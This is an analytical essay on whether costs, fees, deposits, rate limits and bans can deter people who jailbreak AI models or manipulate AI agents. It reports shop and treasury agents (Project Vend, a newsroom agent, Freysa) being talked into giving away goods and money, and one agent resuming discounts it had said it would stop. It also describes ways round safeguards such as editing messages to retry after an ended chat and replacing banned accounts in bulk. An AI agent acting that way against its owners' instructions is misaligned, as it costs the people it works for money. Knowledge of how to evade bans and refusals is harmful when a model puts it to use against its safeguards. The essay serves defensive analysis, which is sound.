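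Defences can also increase the time an expert needs to jailbreak a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's testing, Davies said that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute had nonetheless broken every system it tested. Seven hours is a long time for a casual attacker, but not for somebody planning a serious crime.

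### Newer models and a public contest

More recent results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public contests to attack them. The tracker gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, it is 5.7% and 6.2%.

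If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 70 attempts on average to get chemical help from GPT-6.2 Astra and about 18 from Gemini 4 Neon. These numbers are not comparable with FAR.AI's, because one harmful answer is much easier to get than a jailbreak that works across a field. But they show that p is still well above zero for some of the newest models.

The company's latest contest ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models and broke them 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8% per message. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. Participants averaged more than 1,200 messages each, which is a good indication of how persistent people can be when they lose only time on a failed message.

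Yet only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, achieved any break. If everyone had sent 1,200 messages with an independent 2.8% chance on each, practically everyone would have succeeded. Some of those who failed may have sent only a handful of messages. But those who succeeded averaged about 133 breaks each, which suggests they were more skilled or had found something they could reuse. Persistence may achieve little for a weak attacker, while a strong one may have a chance of success per message many times the average. A defender who knows only the average could overestimate the danger from most people and badly underestimate the danger from a few.

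### Success rates without an attempt budget

An attempt budget is the number of tries an attacker gets before the tester records a failure. A success rate means little without one. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against prompt injection when an attacker gives the model instructions directly and 97.13% robust when the instructions are hidden in material it reads. If the remaining 2.87% is the chance that any one hidden instruction works, and attempts are independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 tries and a 95% chance in 100. For direct instructions, the chance in 100 tries would be 1%.

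Those calculations would be wrong if the model always failed in 2.87% of test cases and never failed in the rest, which would give the same overall percentage. Repeating an attack would then achieve nothing in the other cases, but an attacker who knew which cases were weak would need only one try.

System cards, the documents in which developers publish test results for a new model, sometimes give a budget. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, drew on the 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 and reported a success rate of 0.41% for prompt injection in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attackers adapted to the model and had 200 attempts per scenario. Even with the budget stated, the headline figure has two possible meanings:

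- If 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, 200 independent attempts would give a 56% chance of at least one success.
- If attackers broke 0.41% of scenarios within 200 attempts, the chance per attempt would be about one in 49,000.

On the first reading, a patient attacker could usually defeat the agent, while on the second, few people would bother to attack it. A developer can cut p a great deal without doing much to stop someone who keeps trying, so the first reading would also mean a smaller improvement over Claude Opus 4.8 after many attempts. Opus 4.8's rate per attempt is five times as high as Claude Fable 5's, but its chance of being defeated within 200 attempts would be about 99%, less than twice as high as Fable 5's.

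Other evidence points to progress on prompt injection. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark run by Gray Swan. Anthropic based its assessment of Fable 5's resistance to such attacks on that model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next system card, notes a further improvement. Neither statement is enough to work out what an attacker would have to spend.

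Changing the attacker's budget can also change how models compare. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* covers tests of 15 models, in which attackers either sent a single message or carried on a conversation. Single messages succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% of the time against GPT-5.4. In conversations, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. Both models are older now, but a buyer who had looked only at the single-message results would have missed this large difference. Conversation didn't always help the attacker, since success rates fell for all three versions of Amazon's Nova.

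Comparing attacks by success rate alone has the same problem, because it leaves out the number of calls each attack makes. Menon and Cheng tested several methods on Zephyr, a small and fairly old model. One method called the model once per request and succeeded on about 61% of requests, while another used 20 calls per request and succeeded on 60%.

### Talking an agent into a bad deal

Systematic evidence is much scarcer for agents that buy, sell or give refunds. The best-known case is Project Vend, in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic reported that employees talked the agent into handing out discount codes and giving some goods away. The agent announced that it would stop offering discounts, but resumed within days. Later that year, journalists at The Wall Street Journal persuaded a similar agent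 in their newsroom to give away nearly all its stock, and its business ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

The customers in both experiments were trying to find the agent's limits, with the owners' approval. The models used are more than a year old, and today's models may well bargain better. Neither experiment provides a success rate per attempt, but a refused customer lost only the time it took to type a message. If an item is worth $20 and each message has a one in 50 chance of getting it free, a message is worth 40 cents to the customer on average, and someone who can write three a minute would make $72 an hour.

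## Does charging for each attempt deter attackers?

If each message cost more than 40 cents, people making those requests for a free $20 item would lose money on average, but they might keep asking anyway. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Freysa, a November 2024 game in which players paid for each attempt to persuade an AI agent to give away its money.

### The Freysa game

Freysa's developers put the AI agent in charge of a pot of cryptocurrency and instructed it never to hand the money over. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10, and the fee rose 0.78% with each message, up to a cap of $4,500. After 482 messages from 195 people, one player persuaded the agent to release the pot, by then worth $47,316.

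The last message cost $449.22, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, or $444.36, according to the software developer Simon Willison (*0xfreysa/agent*, 2024). Dividing the fee by the prize gives a break-even success rate of about one in 105.

That is a low bar for a fee that had risen to about 45 times its starting level. The fee did so little because 70% of it went into the prize. SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the game's published code, puts the starting prize at $3,000. With that figure, the rules imply the following:

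| Messages already sent | Next fee | Prize | Break-even success rate | Break-even rate had the prize stayed at $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $3,000 | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 100 | $22 | $4,050 | 0.54% | 0.73% |
| 250 | $70 | $8,360 | 0.83% | 2.3% |
| 480 | $417 | $39,500 | 1.06% | 14% |

The actual final fee and prize were somewhat higher than in the last row, perhaps because the cryptocurrency that players paid in gained value during the game. Under these rules, the prize rises with the fee, so the break-even rate can never exceed 1.1% (0.78% divided by 70%). If the prize had been fixed, the last few messages would have made sense only to someone who expected to succeed about one time in seven.

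Half of the remaining 30% of the fees also went back to players and the other half went to later rounds, according to emailed answers that the developers passed on to The Block in the agent's name. Players as a group therefore got back 85 cents of every dollar they spent. By the published schedule, 482 messages cost about $53,000 in total. After the returned fees and the $3,000 starting prize, the group lost about $5,000, or roughly $10 a message.

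Players could also learn from one another's public failures, so one person might pay $50 to send a message and everyone else could learn from it for free. Willison notes that anyone could also inspect the agent's instructions and source code. Because the game invited attacks, nobody had to fear a ban or a lawsuit, and many players may have been paying partly for entertainment. They could also hope to get some money back without winning. If nobody won before time ran out, the rules divided the pot among the players, with a larger share for whoever had sent the last message.

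One success in 482 messages is a rate of 0.2%, which is below the break-even rate at every stage of the game. If every message had a 0.2% chance of success, none was worth its fee. But a single success is weak evidence, compatible with a true rate from about 0.005% to 1.2%. Some players may also have had much better odds than others, or thought they did.

### Did the fees put anyone off?

Freysa's players sent about two and a half messages each, while participants in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest averaged more than 1,200. Freysa's fees may not explain the difference, because people sometimes give up quickly even when attempts are free. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a free challenge in which anyone could email an agent to try to extract a secret. The 2,000 participants made 6,000 attempts, an average of three each.

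Better evidence comes from the second round of Freysa, for which the developers cut the maximum fee to $20. The Block was told that the costs of the first round had scared many people away. So the fees probably deterred some people, but not enough to protect the pot. The second round ended with another win, of $12,920, and at a $20 fee a player needed a success rate of only 0.15% to break even. A third round, with a maximum fee of $200 and 80% of fees going to the prize, paid out $20,843.

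In the email challenge, by contrast, nobody extracted the secret from the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The attempts cost the organiser, Fernando Irarrázaval, about $500 in model fees, or 8 cents each, and Google suspended the agent's account because it received so much email. Charging 8 cents per attempt would have covered the model fees, but the agent kept its secret without a charge.

Six thousand failed attempts imply an average success rate below about 0.05%, but only for attacks like the ones people tried. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval writes that most were one-off attempts and that a patient attacker exchanging 20 emails with the agent would have been more dangerous. An agent that answers refund requests has to reply, so it is exposed to that kind of attacker.

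### What a cleaner test would need

A better experiment would fix the prize in advance, pay it from the defender's own money, and keep each person's attempts private. It would randomly assign people different fees, including no fee, and count those who saw the fee and never started. Freysa's records leave these people out because they cover only those who paid.

A contest will always attract people who enjoy attacking things. A shop could avoid this by asking randomly chosen customers for a small refundable deposit with each refund claim, then comparing how many baseless claims they and other customers make. It would also need to compare the number of honest claims, to check that the deposit doesn't deter those just as much.

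Later games have come closer in some respects. In Nethermind's *Teeception*, which its developers described as still in development, people who deploy an agent earn money from the fees on failed attempts. Whatever share they keep does not enlarge the prize, which removes Freysa's main weakness as a deterrent. JailbreakMe's *Quick Start* describes tournaments, each with its own prize and price per message. Varying the price while keeping the agent and prize the same would reproduce much of the experiment described above, but there seem to be no published results of that kind.

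The largest of the later challenges had 14,959 participants. *Stormrae Hosts Record Breaking Solana-Based AI Challenge With 15,000 Participants* (2026), a press release from the organisers in The Defiant, reports that five of 64,526 prompts succeeded and that the winners took more than $28,000. That is about 43 cents of prize money per prompt. With a higher fee than that, the average prompt would have lost money, though a skilled player could still have profited.

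### Postage for email

The idea of charging for attempts is much older than AI agents. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that senders spend computing time on each message as a kind of postage.

In their scheme, the sender's computer must solve a puzzle before the recipient's mail program will accept the message. Solving it might take ten seconds and checking the solution a hundredth of a second. The puzzle depends on the message, the time and the recipient, so a solution can't be reused, and solving many puzzles together saves no work. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but at ten seconds per message, a computer sending bulk mail could send only 8,640 messages a day. This method is now called proof of work, and the cryptocurrency Bitcoin uses a version of it.

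Dwork and Naor preferred puzzles to ordinary usage fees. They did not want a note between friends to cost as much as a stamp, and they thought such fees would make people use email too little. They also doubted that a fee covering the real cost of sending an email, plus a profit for the provider, would deter junk mail. Recipients could exempt frequent correspondents from the puzzle. Approved bulk senders could pay money instead, which the system could pass on to the recipients.

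Twelve years later, Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that running a computer cost at most $1 a day and assumed a spammer would want another $1 a day in profit from it. Advertisers had paid as much as a tenth of a cent per email in the past and might do so again. At that price, a spammer could earn the $2 by sending 2,000 emails a day, so the puzzle for each email had to take at least 43 seconds to keep the spammer below that number.

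An average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. The limit of 2,000 left honest users less room than this suggests, because spammers would buy faster machines than honest users had. Even with puzzles designed to narrow the gap, Laurie and Clayton allowed for a fourfold difference in speed, which left honest users able to send about eight times the average.

Spammers could also use other people's computers. If they controlled a million of them, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would require limiting each machine to 250 messages a day by making each message take nearly six minutes of computing. Honest users could then send only about four times the average number of daily emails, and sending the average number would take almost six hours of computing.

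Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Depending on the limit, between 0.6% and 1.6% of customers sent more email in a day than the scheme would allow. Many people turn on their computer shortly before sending email, so an hourly limit was more realistic. That limit would have obstructed between 5% and 13% of customers. They concluded that requiring proof of work for every email was not viable.

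Theft weakens a money fee in the same way. When an attacker pays with a stolen card or someone else's account, the loss falls on the owner or the bank.

Large email providers eventually brought spam under control without postage. According to a programming course on the website Nakamoto, they used machine learning and records of senders' reputations, which their huge collections of email made possible.

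### Why an agent may be easier to protect than an inbox

Laurie and Clayton's objection depends on honest senders and spammers sending fairly similar numbers of emails per machine. Honest customers and attackers at a shop differ far more in how many requests they send. An honest customer may write to the refund agent twice, while an attacker with a one in 500 chance per request needs 500 requests on average. A 10-cent fee per request costs the honest customer 20 cents and the attacker $50, which is the value of the refund. This gap widens as the success rate per attempt falls, so fees work best for agents that are already hard to fool.

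Charging for each attempt works badly when the prize is large and honest people make many requests. Suppose a successful jailbreak is worth $10,000 to the attacker and each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success. The attacker would break even at a charge of $10 per attempt, but an honest programmer who makes 200 requests a day would then pay $2,000 a day.

### Charging only for suspicious requests

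A developer can spare most honest users by taking a deposit with each request and returning it unless the system detects an attack. If the system flags half of all attacks, a $20 deposit costs the attacker $10 per attempt on average, the same as the flat fee. What it costs honest users depends on the false block rate, here the share of honest requests that the system wrongly flags:

| False block rate | Average cost to an honest user per request, $10 flat fee | Average cost to an honest user per request, $20 deposit |
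|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 | 2 cents |
| 1% | $10 | 20 cents |
| 10% | $10 | $2 |
| 50% | $10 | $10 |

If f is the false block rate and d the chance of detecting an attack, the honest user's average loss per request is

pV × f/d

A deposit therefore costs honest users less on average than a flat fee, as long as the system flags attacks more often than it flags honest requests. Poor detection raises both the required deposit and the average cost to honest users. If the system caught only one attack in 20, the deposit would have to be $200, and a 1% false block rate would cost honest users an average of $2 a request.

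Losses are also uneven across users, which the average doesn't show. With a 1% false block rate, an honest user who makes 100 requests a month has a 63% chance of losing at least one $20 deposit that month. Attacks are usually rare. If 100 of 100,000 requests are attacks, the system correctly flags 50 of them and wrongly flags 999 honest requests, so about 95% of the forfeited money comes from honest users.

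A company that keeps forfeited deposits has little reason to fix its detector. It could avoid this conflict of interest by giving the deposits away, much as Dwork and Naor suggested passing bulk-mail fees on to recipients. A quick appeals process would also help, though someone would have to pay the people who hear the appeals.

### Prices that rise with suspicion

Another option is to require more work from users who do something suspicious. Liu and Camp (2006) proposed such a scheme in *Proof of Work can Work*, in reply to Laurie and Clayton. A new sender's computer has to work for 350 seconds per email. After 14 emails without a spam flag, the requirement drops to 10 seconds, but a single flag raises it back to 350.

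They assumed that filters caught 98% to 99% of spam and wrongly flagged about 1% of honest email. A spammer would then need the full 350 seconds of computing for almost every email. An honest sender would average more than the advertised 10 seconds, because each false flag means another 14 emails at 350 seconds each. If the requirement drops only after 14 unflagged emails in a row, the long-run average is about 55 seconds per email at a 1% false flag rate, 15 seconds at 0.1% and three minutes at 5%. This is clearly better than requiring 350 seconds from everyone, but at the 1% rate, sending 60 emails a day would still take nearly an hour of computing.

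Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, tested a defence that makes model extraction take more work as the attack continues. In model extraction, an attacker asks an AI model many questions and trains a copy on the answers. The defence estimates how much each user's questions have revealed about the model and compares the total with what an ordinary user's questions would have revealed. The further a user is above that level, the harder the puzzle they must solve before seeing the next answer.

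They tested this on image classifiers, which are much simpler than today's chatbots. Collecting the answers took a legitimate user 3% to 23% longer, while attackers who sent unrelated photographs needed 40 to 290 times as long. But attackers who had realistic images of the kind the model was built for were slowed by no more than 24%, because their questions looked like a legitimate user's. Their copies of the model were also the most accurate, or close to it.

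The same is presumably true of manipulation, since charging for each attempt easily deters a customer who sends a thousand rewordings of one request but not one who writes a single plausible lie. An attacker could also spread questions over several accounts to keep each account's total low. Dziedzic and colleagues suggested setting the charge for each question separately to prevent this, but left testing it to future work.

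### Fees and deposits between AI agents

Very small payments never caught on because people dislike deciding whether each web page is worth a few cents, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Software can make such decisions quickly by following its owner's rules. The internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI crawlers for access. The payment system x402, launched in May 2025, lets an agent pay for a web request as part of making it.

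Agents now make many of these payments. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, counted 66 million x402 payments between late March and late August 2026, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent. A seller who charges a cent per request already makes attackers pay for each attempt. But one cent deters someone seeking a $50 refund only if each request has less than a one in 5,000 chance of succeeding. For a $10,000 prize, the chance must be below one in a million.

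Proposed deposits between agents are larger. Most would be posted by the agent providing a service, to protect its clients, whereas a refund agent would need a deposit from the customer. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that handles other people's money and can either work honestly or steal what it holds and return under a new identity. Suppose the agent could steal half the money passing through it, earns a 5% fee for honest work, loses 2% of any deposit to the cost of tying up the money, and can get a new identity for free. By the paper's formula, leaving aside the value of the agent's reputation, it must deposit about 46% of the money it handles before theft stops being the better choice in the short run. Tying up that much would cost it nearly a fifth of its honest income. Gatta and colleagues warn that a larger deposit makes both theft and honest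 work less attractive.

Deposits also have to be larger when cheating is harder to detect. *BE-CTDE* (2026) derives a rule for agents that forfeit a stake s when the system flags them and gain b when it does not. Honesty pays if the chance of detection exceeds

b / (s + b)

To deter an attack that would gain $100, the stake must exceed $11 if the chance of detection is 90%, about $200 if it is 33%, and $9,900 if it is 1%. The proposal destroys part of each forfeited stake and divides the rest among the agents that were not flagged.

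Low detection rates are a realistic worry. *AgentCity* (2026), another proposal, puts the chance of catching work that has the right format but the wrong meaning at about zero for a simple automated comparison, 33% to 67% when several agents do the same task and a model compares the results, and 70% to 90% when a person checks. If the chance is zero, no deposit is large enough. Human checks make moderate deposits workable, but they are too expensive for one-cent requests. Ramji and colleagues point out that even existing services that hold a payment until a third party judges the work can have a $1 minimum, a hundred times the typical payment.

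Ramji and colleagues also ran one of the few tests of such costs against attackers, although the attackers were simulated and were trying to inflate a seller's reputation, not to manipulate an agent. A dishonest seller can create fake customers who pay for its service. Because the money moves between the seller's own accounts, the seller loses only transaction fees. Ramji and colleagues therefore rate a seller by tracing payments outward from the sellers a buyer already uses. To raise its rating, a dishonest seller has to have its fake customers spend money at those honest sellers, and it never gets that money back.

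In simulations based on the real payment records of 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost an attacker 20% of those buyers' total spending, compared with 0.9% under a standard recommendation method. There seems to be no published trial of deposits in which people attack an AI agent with their own money at stake.

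## Do rate limits and bans make failure costly?

A shop that doesn't want to charge for messages can restrict accounts instead. A rate limit caps the number of attempts an account can make in a given period, so the attacker has to wait after reaching it. A ban takes the account away. How much either one sets the attacker back depends largely on how easily they can get another account.

### Rate limits

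In the earlier example, the prize is $10,000 and each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success. If the service allows each account ten attempts a day, an attacker with one account needs 100 days on average. With 1,000 accounts, the attacker can make 10,000 attempts a day and needs about two and a half hours. The expected number of attempts is a thousand either way, so the extra accounts are the only added expense. At 10 cents each, they cost $100, or 1% of the prize.

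Waiting may take little effort even with one account, because a script can send ten messages every morning while its owner does something else. The delay matters more to someone who needs the prize soon or expects the weakness to disappear. If the service fixes the weakness after 30 days, the attacker with one account gets 300 attempts and has a 26% chance of success. With 1,000 accounts, success is practically certain on the first day.

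Tight limits also get in the way of honest users. A programmer who makes 200 requests a day can't work with an allowance of ten, and raising the allowance to 200 cuts the single-account attacker's average wait to five days. The service could count only refused requests, much as banks count wrong PINs. This suits a refund agent, whose refused claims can be identified, better than a general chatbot, which sometimes refuses harmless requests. Those refusals would use up honest users' allowances.

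A cap on total attempts across all accounts would stop the attacker with 1,000 accounts. But that attacker could then use up the whole quota every morning and shut out the customers.

A shop can do better by limiting claims per order. If it allows three claims on each order, a new account gives an attacker no extra attempts without a new purchase, so the shop doesn't need to know which accounts belong together. Three attempts at a $50 refund, each with a one in 500 chance, are worth about 30 cents on average, which is less than the postage for sending most goods back. This approach is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which has nothing as convenient as orders to count.

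### Ending the conversation

An agent can also end a conversation itself. In August 2025 Anthropic gave its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in its consumer chat apps. Anthropic developed the feature mainly because it was unsure whether its models have interests that matter morally, though it also saw some relevance to safeguards. The models are supposed to end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks. They are not supposed to do so if someone may be at imminent risk of harm.

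The user can't send new messages in the ended conversation but can open a new one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, an option Anthropic kept so that people wouldn't lose long-running conversations. An attacker can use it to return to the point just before the refusal and try another wording, so an ended chat sets them back about a minute. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Anthropic lets Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations*, one commenter noted that Anthropic had deliberately left it easy to keep querying Claude afterwards.

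Without the editing option, a failed attempt would be a bigger setback for attackers who work up to a request over many messages. Suppose the build-up takes 20 minutes and one attempt in 50 succeeds. An attacker who started from scratch each time would need nearly 17 hours on average. If editing allowed a retry every minute, the same number of attempts would take little more than an hour. Removing the option would mainly affect people who type by hand, since a script can resend the earlier messages in seconds.

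Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, quotes the company's explanation that the rule covers only extreme cases with no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and model testing remain allowed. According to Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, the rule is enforced mainly by ending the chat, and the new wording doesn't explicitly mention bans. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that Claude can end chats on Claude.ai and in the programming tool Claude Code. Goa found no published figures on how often it does so.

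The News International's *Can you get banned for insulting Claude?* (2026) cautions against taking the silence about bans as a promise not to ban. That seems right, because the policy as a whole lets Anthropic warn, throttle, suspend or terminate anyone it suspects of a violation, and it also prohibits unauthorised jailbreaking and prompt injection. Someone who keeps probing Claude therefore risks losing their account as well as the chat.

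### A ban costs what a new identity costs

An attacker who can replace a banned account loses the price of the replacement and anything of value left in the old one. Ford and Strauss, two computer scientists at MIT, argued in 2008 that the real cause of bad behaviour online is disposable identities, not the anonymity that people blame for it. If an email service bans a user for sending spam, for example, the user can open another account.

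*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) explains why this is hard to prevent. It covers networks in which many computers cooperate with nobody in charge. Such networks often give the same task to several machines in case one is hostile. This precaution fails if one machine poses as several, which Douceur called a Sybil attack.

Computers that know each other only through messages can try to expose one machine posing as several by setting a task too big for one machine, such as solving many puzzles at once. But an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as a hundred members. And if members don't all take the test at the same moment, the attacker can pass it under any number of names, one after another. Letting existing members vouch for new ones fails too, because enough false members can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that a large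 network with no central authority to certify identities has no practical way to rule out such Sybil attacks.

People sign up for online services at different times, so one person with one computer can sign up a thousand times. A shop or AI company can verify identities itself, but it usually relies on an outside body, such as a phone company or a government, to certify them. Douceur warned that an unrelated change at the outside body can undermine such a system. For example, if a phone company starts selling numbers for less, getting round a ban also becomes cheaper.

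### Why newcomers pay dues

Disposable identities also harm honest people. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled a large population of players who meet in random pairs. If both players cooperate, each gets one point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets two points and the victim loses one. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can look up what a player has done under a given name, but not who the player is.

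When names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the last round, so cheating brings no net gain. But if players can change names freely, a cheater can keep the extra point and return as a newcomer. The players could threaten to end all cooperation after any act of cheating, but then a single accidental one would end it for everybody.

Cooperation can survive even when players can change names freely, if established players sometimes cheat newcomers. A newcomer has to put up with this before counting as established. Anyone who cheats and then changes names has to go through it again, which cancels the gain from cheating. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players need to cheat the newcomers they meet about 58% of the time. This loses about 5% of the points that full cooperation would have produced. Friedman and Resnick proved that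 no equilibrium does significantly better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes.

Newcomers to early online trading sometimes faced dues. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before mailing the goods, and newcomers to a card-trading forum had to send their cards first. Similarly, an AI service can give new accounts lower limits, and a shop can send a new customer's refund claim to a person instead of the agent.

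Suppose an AI service gives full access only after a month on a $20 subscription. If the service detects half of all failures and bans the account each time, the attacker seeking the $10,000 prize roughly breaks even when a replacement account costs $20. Honest newcomers also pay the $20, but only once, and they get a month's use for it. The deterrent is weaker if the attacker can resell that month of access or already has a stock of old accounts.

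Friedman and Resnick also considered a plain entry fee, but objected that people differ in how much they mind paying. In their example, a wealthy player minds losing a given sum a hundredth as much as a poor one does, so a fee high enough to deter rich cheats keeps out poor honest people. AI services have the same problem on a larger scale, since their users include both students and companies with large budgets.

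### Networks of fraudulent accounts

Some attackers run thousands of accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic says they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account.

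Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to spot. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

Even if each of the 24,000 accounts had cost $5, the total would have been $120,000, or less than a cent per exchange. The copiers could bear that more easily than someone looking for a jailbreak, because most of the copiers' exchanges presumably produced something useful. For them, replacing banned accounts was a routine expense. But once such a network exists, it can also serve other customers, including people who expect most of their attempts to fail.

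### What a fake account costs

Many online services text a code to each new user's phone, assuming that each phone belongs to a different person. Vendors sell these codes in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of the codes for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The last two columns below use these prices for the $50 refund and the $10,000 prize, with the same odds per attempt as before. Both columns assume that the service detects half of failures, bans the account each time and accepts the phone code as proof of identity.

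| Country of the phone number | Price of one code | Average cost of bans before winning a $50 refund | Average cost of bans before winning a $10,000 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $1,230 | $2,460 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $808 | $1,620 |
| United States | $0.26 | $65 | $130 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $25 | $50 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $20 | $40 |

Bans make pursuing the refund unprofitable at American prices, but at British prices the attacker would still make $25. The $10,000 prize remains worth pursuing even at Japanese prices. Bans can therefore deter attackers seeking small sums, provided the defender catches a good share of failed attempts.

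Attackers anywhere can buy verification codes from the cheapest country whose phone numbers a service accepts. A local shop might accept only local numbers. An AI company with customers around the world could refuse numbers from countries where codes are cheap, but it would also turn away the honest users there.

The advertised price is also somewhat too low. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If a vendor charged for failures, a 21% success rate would mean paying nearly five times the advertised price for each working code. Much of the difference came from whether the vendor used physical SIM cards, which platforms find harder to distinguish from an ordinary customer's. Sign-up puzzles add almost nothing to the price. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026)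 reports that services charge at most half a cent to solve each one. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a black market where sellers offer AI access at 70% to 90% below the normal price. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login security. Some sellers open accounts in bulk to collect free trials and credits. One reseller, called Poison Claude, hoarded $100 credits from Amazon's cloud service and had nearly 900 active users. At a company that offered free trials of its video tool, Okta counted more than 105,000 sign-up attempts in a month from 251 internet addresses.

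These offers have the opposite effect of dues. If a new account comes with $100 of free credit, an attacker gains by being banned and starting again, as long as signing up costs less than the credit is worth. A company that wants its bans to deter attackers could withhold the bonus until an account has been used properly for a while, though it would probably lose some honest customers who sign up for the bonus.

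Other sellers offer stolen accounts. Kirk's team examined data taken from 5,871 infected computers and found thousands of still-working login sessions for technology and AI providers. One software architect was billed $25,000 for someone else's usage, and another organisation was billed nearly $1 million. If the provider bans a stolen account, the thief loses whatever they spent to steal or buy it, while the owner may lose the account and the years of work in it.

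### How many accounts Anthropic bans

On its Transparency Hub, a web page of enforcement figures, Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. The last figure is nearly eight times the previous one and averages about 63,000 bans a day.

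| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's counts of banned accounts cover every kind of violation, with no separate figure for jailbreaking. An account can break the rules just because its owner lives in an unsupported country. The two reports from 2025 list only violations of the usage policy, while the two from 2026 add violations of the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. The later increase could come partly from this wider definition and partly from a larger number of users.

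The ban figures are also counts of accounts rather than people. A network that replaces 20,000 banned accounts every week would generate more than half a million bans in six months without losing an operator. A sharp rise in bans may mean that Anthropic has become better at catching violations, or that the same people keep coming back. If bans were an effective deterrent, the number would eventually fall because fewer people would try. It did fall by more than a third in early 2025, but it has risen steeply since. Both changes are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts there would have been if there were no bans.

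### Identity checks

A service can make new identities harder to create by asking for something that people can't easily get twice. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. According to Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), a saved copy of the company's help page, the check applies to a few uses and usually takes less than five minutes. Anthropic accepts only the physical document, not photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs.

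A ban sets an attacker back much more if a new account requires a new passport rather than a new phone number. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the difference, at least for AI accounts. The Cambridge prices offer a hint, since the researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. A Japanese code costs about 49 times as much as a British one, but still less than $5, and the figures don't separate the effect of the ID rules from the cost of the cards.

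Attackers can also buy accounts that have already passed a check. *SecuritySnack*, from the security company DomainTools, reports that sellers offer TikTok accounts that have apparently passed China's national ID verification. It also lists Google advertising accounts that carry extra trust, at prices from £5 to €300. Losing a €300 account to a ban would deter the attacker seeking the $10,000 prize, but losing a £5 account would not. An attacker might also pay someone for the use of their face and passport. The ban then falls on that person, who may not care if they never meant to use the service.

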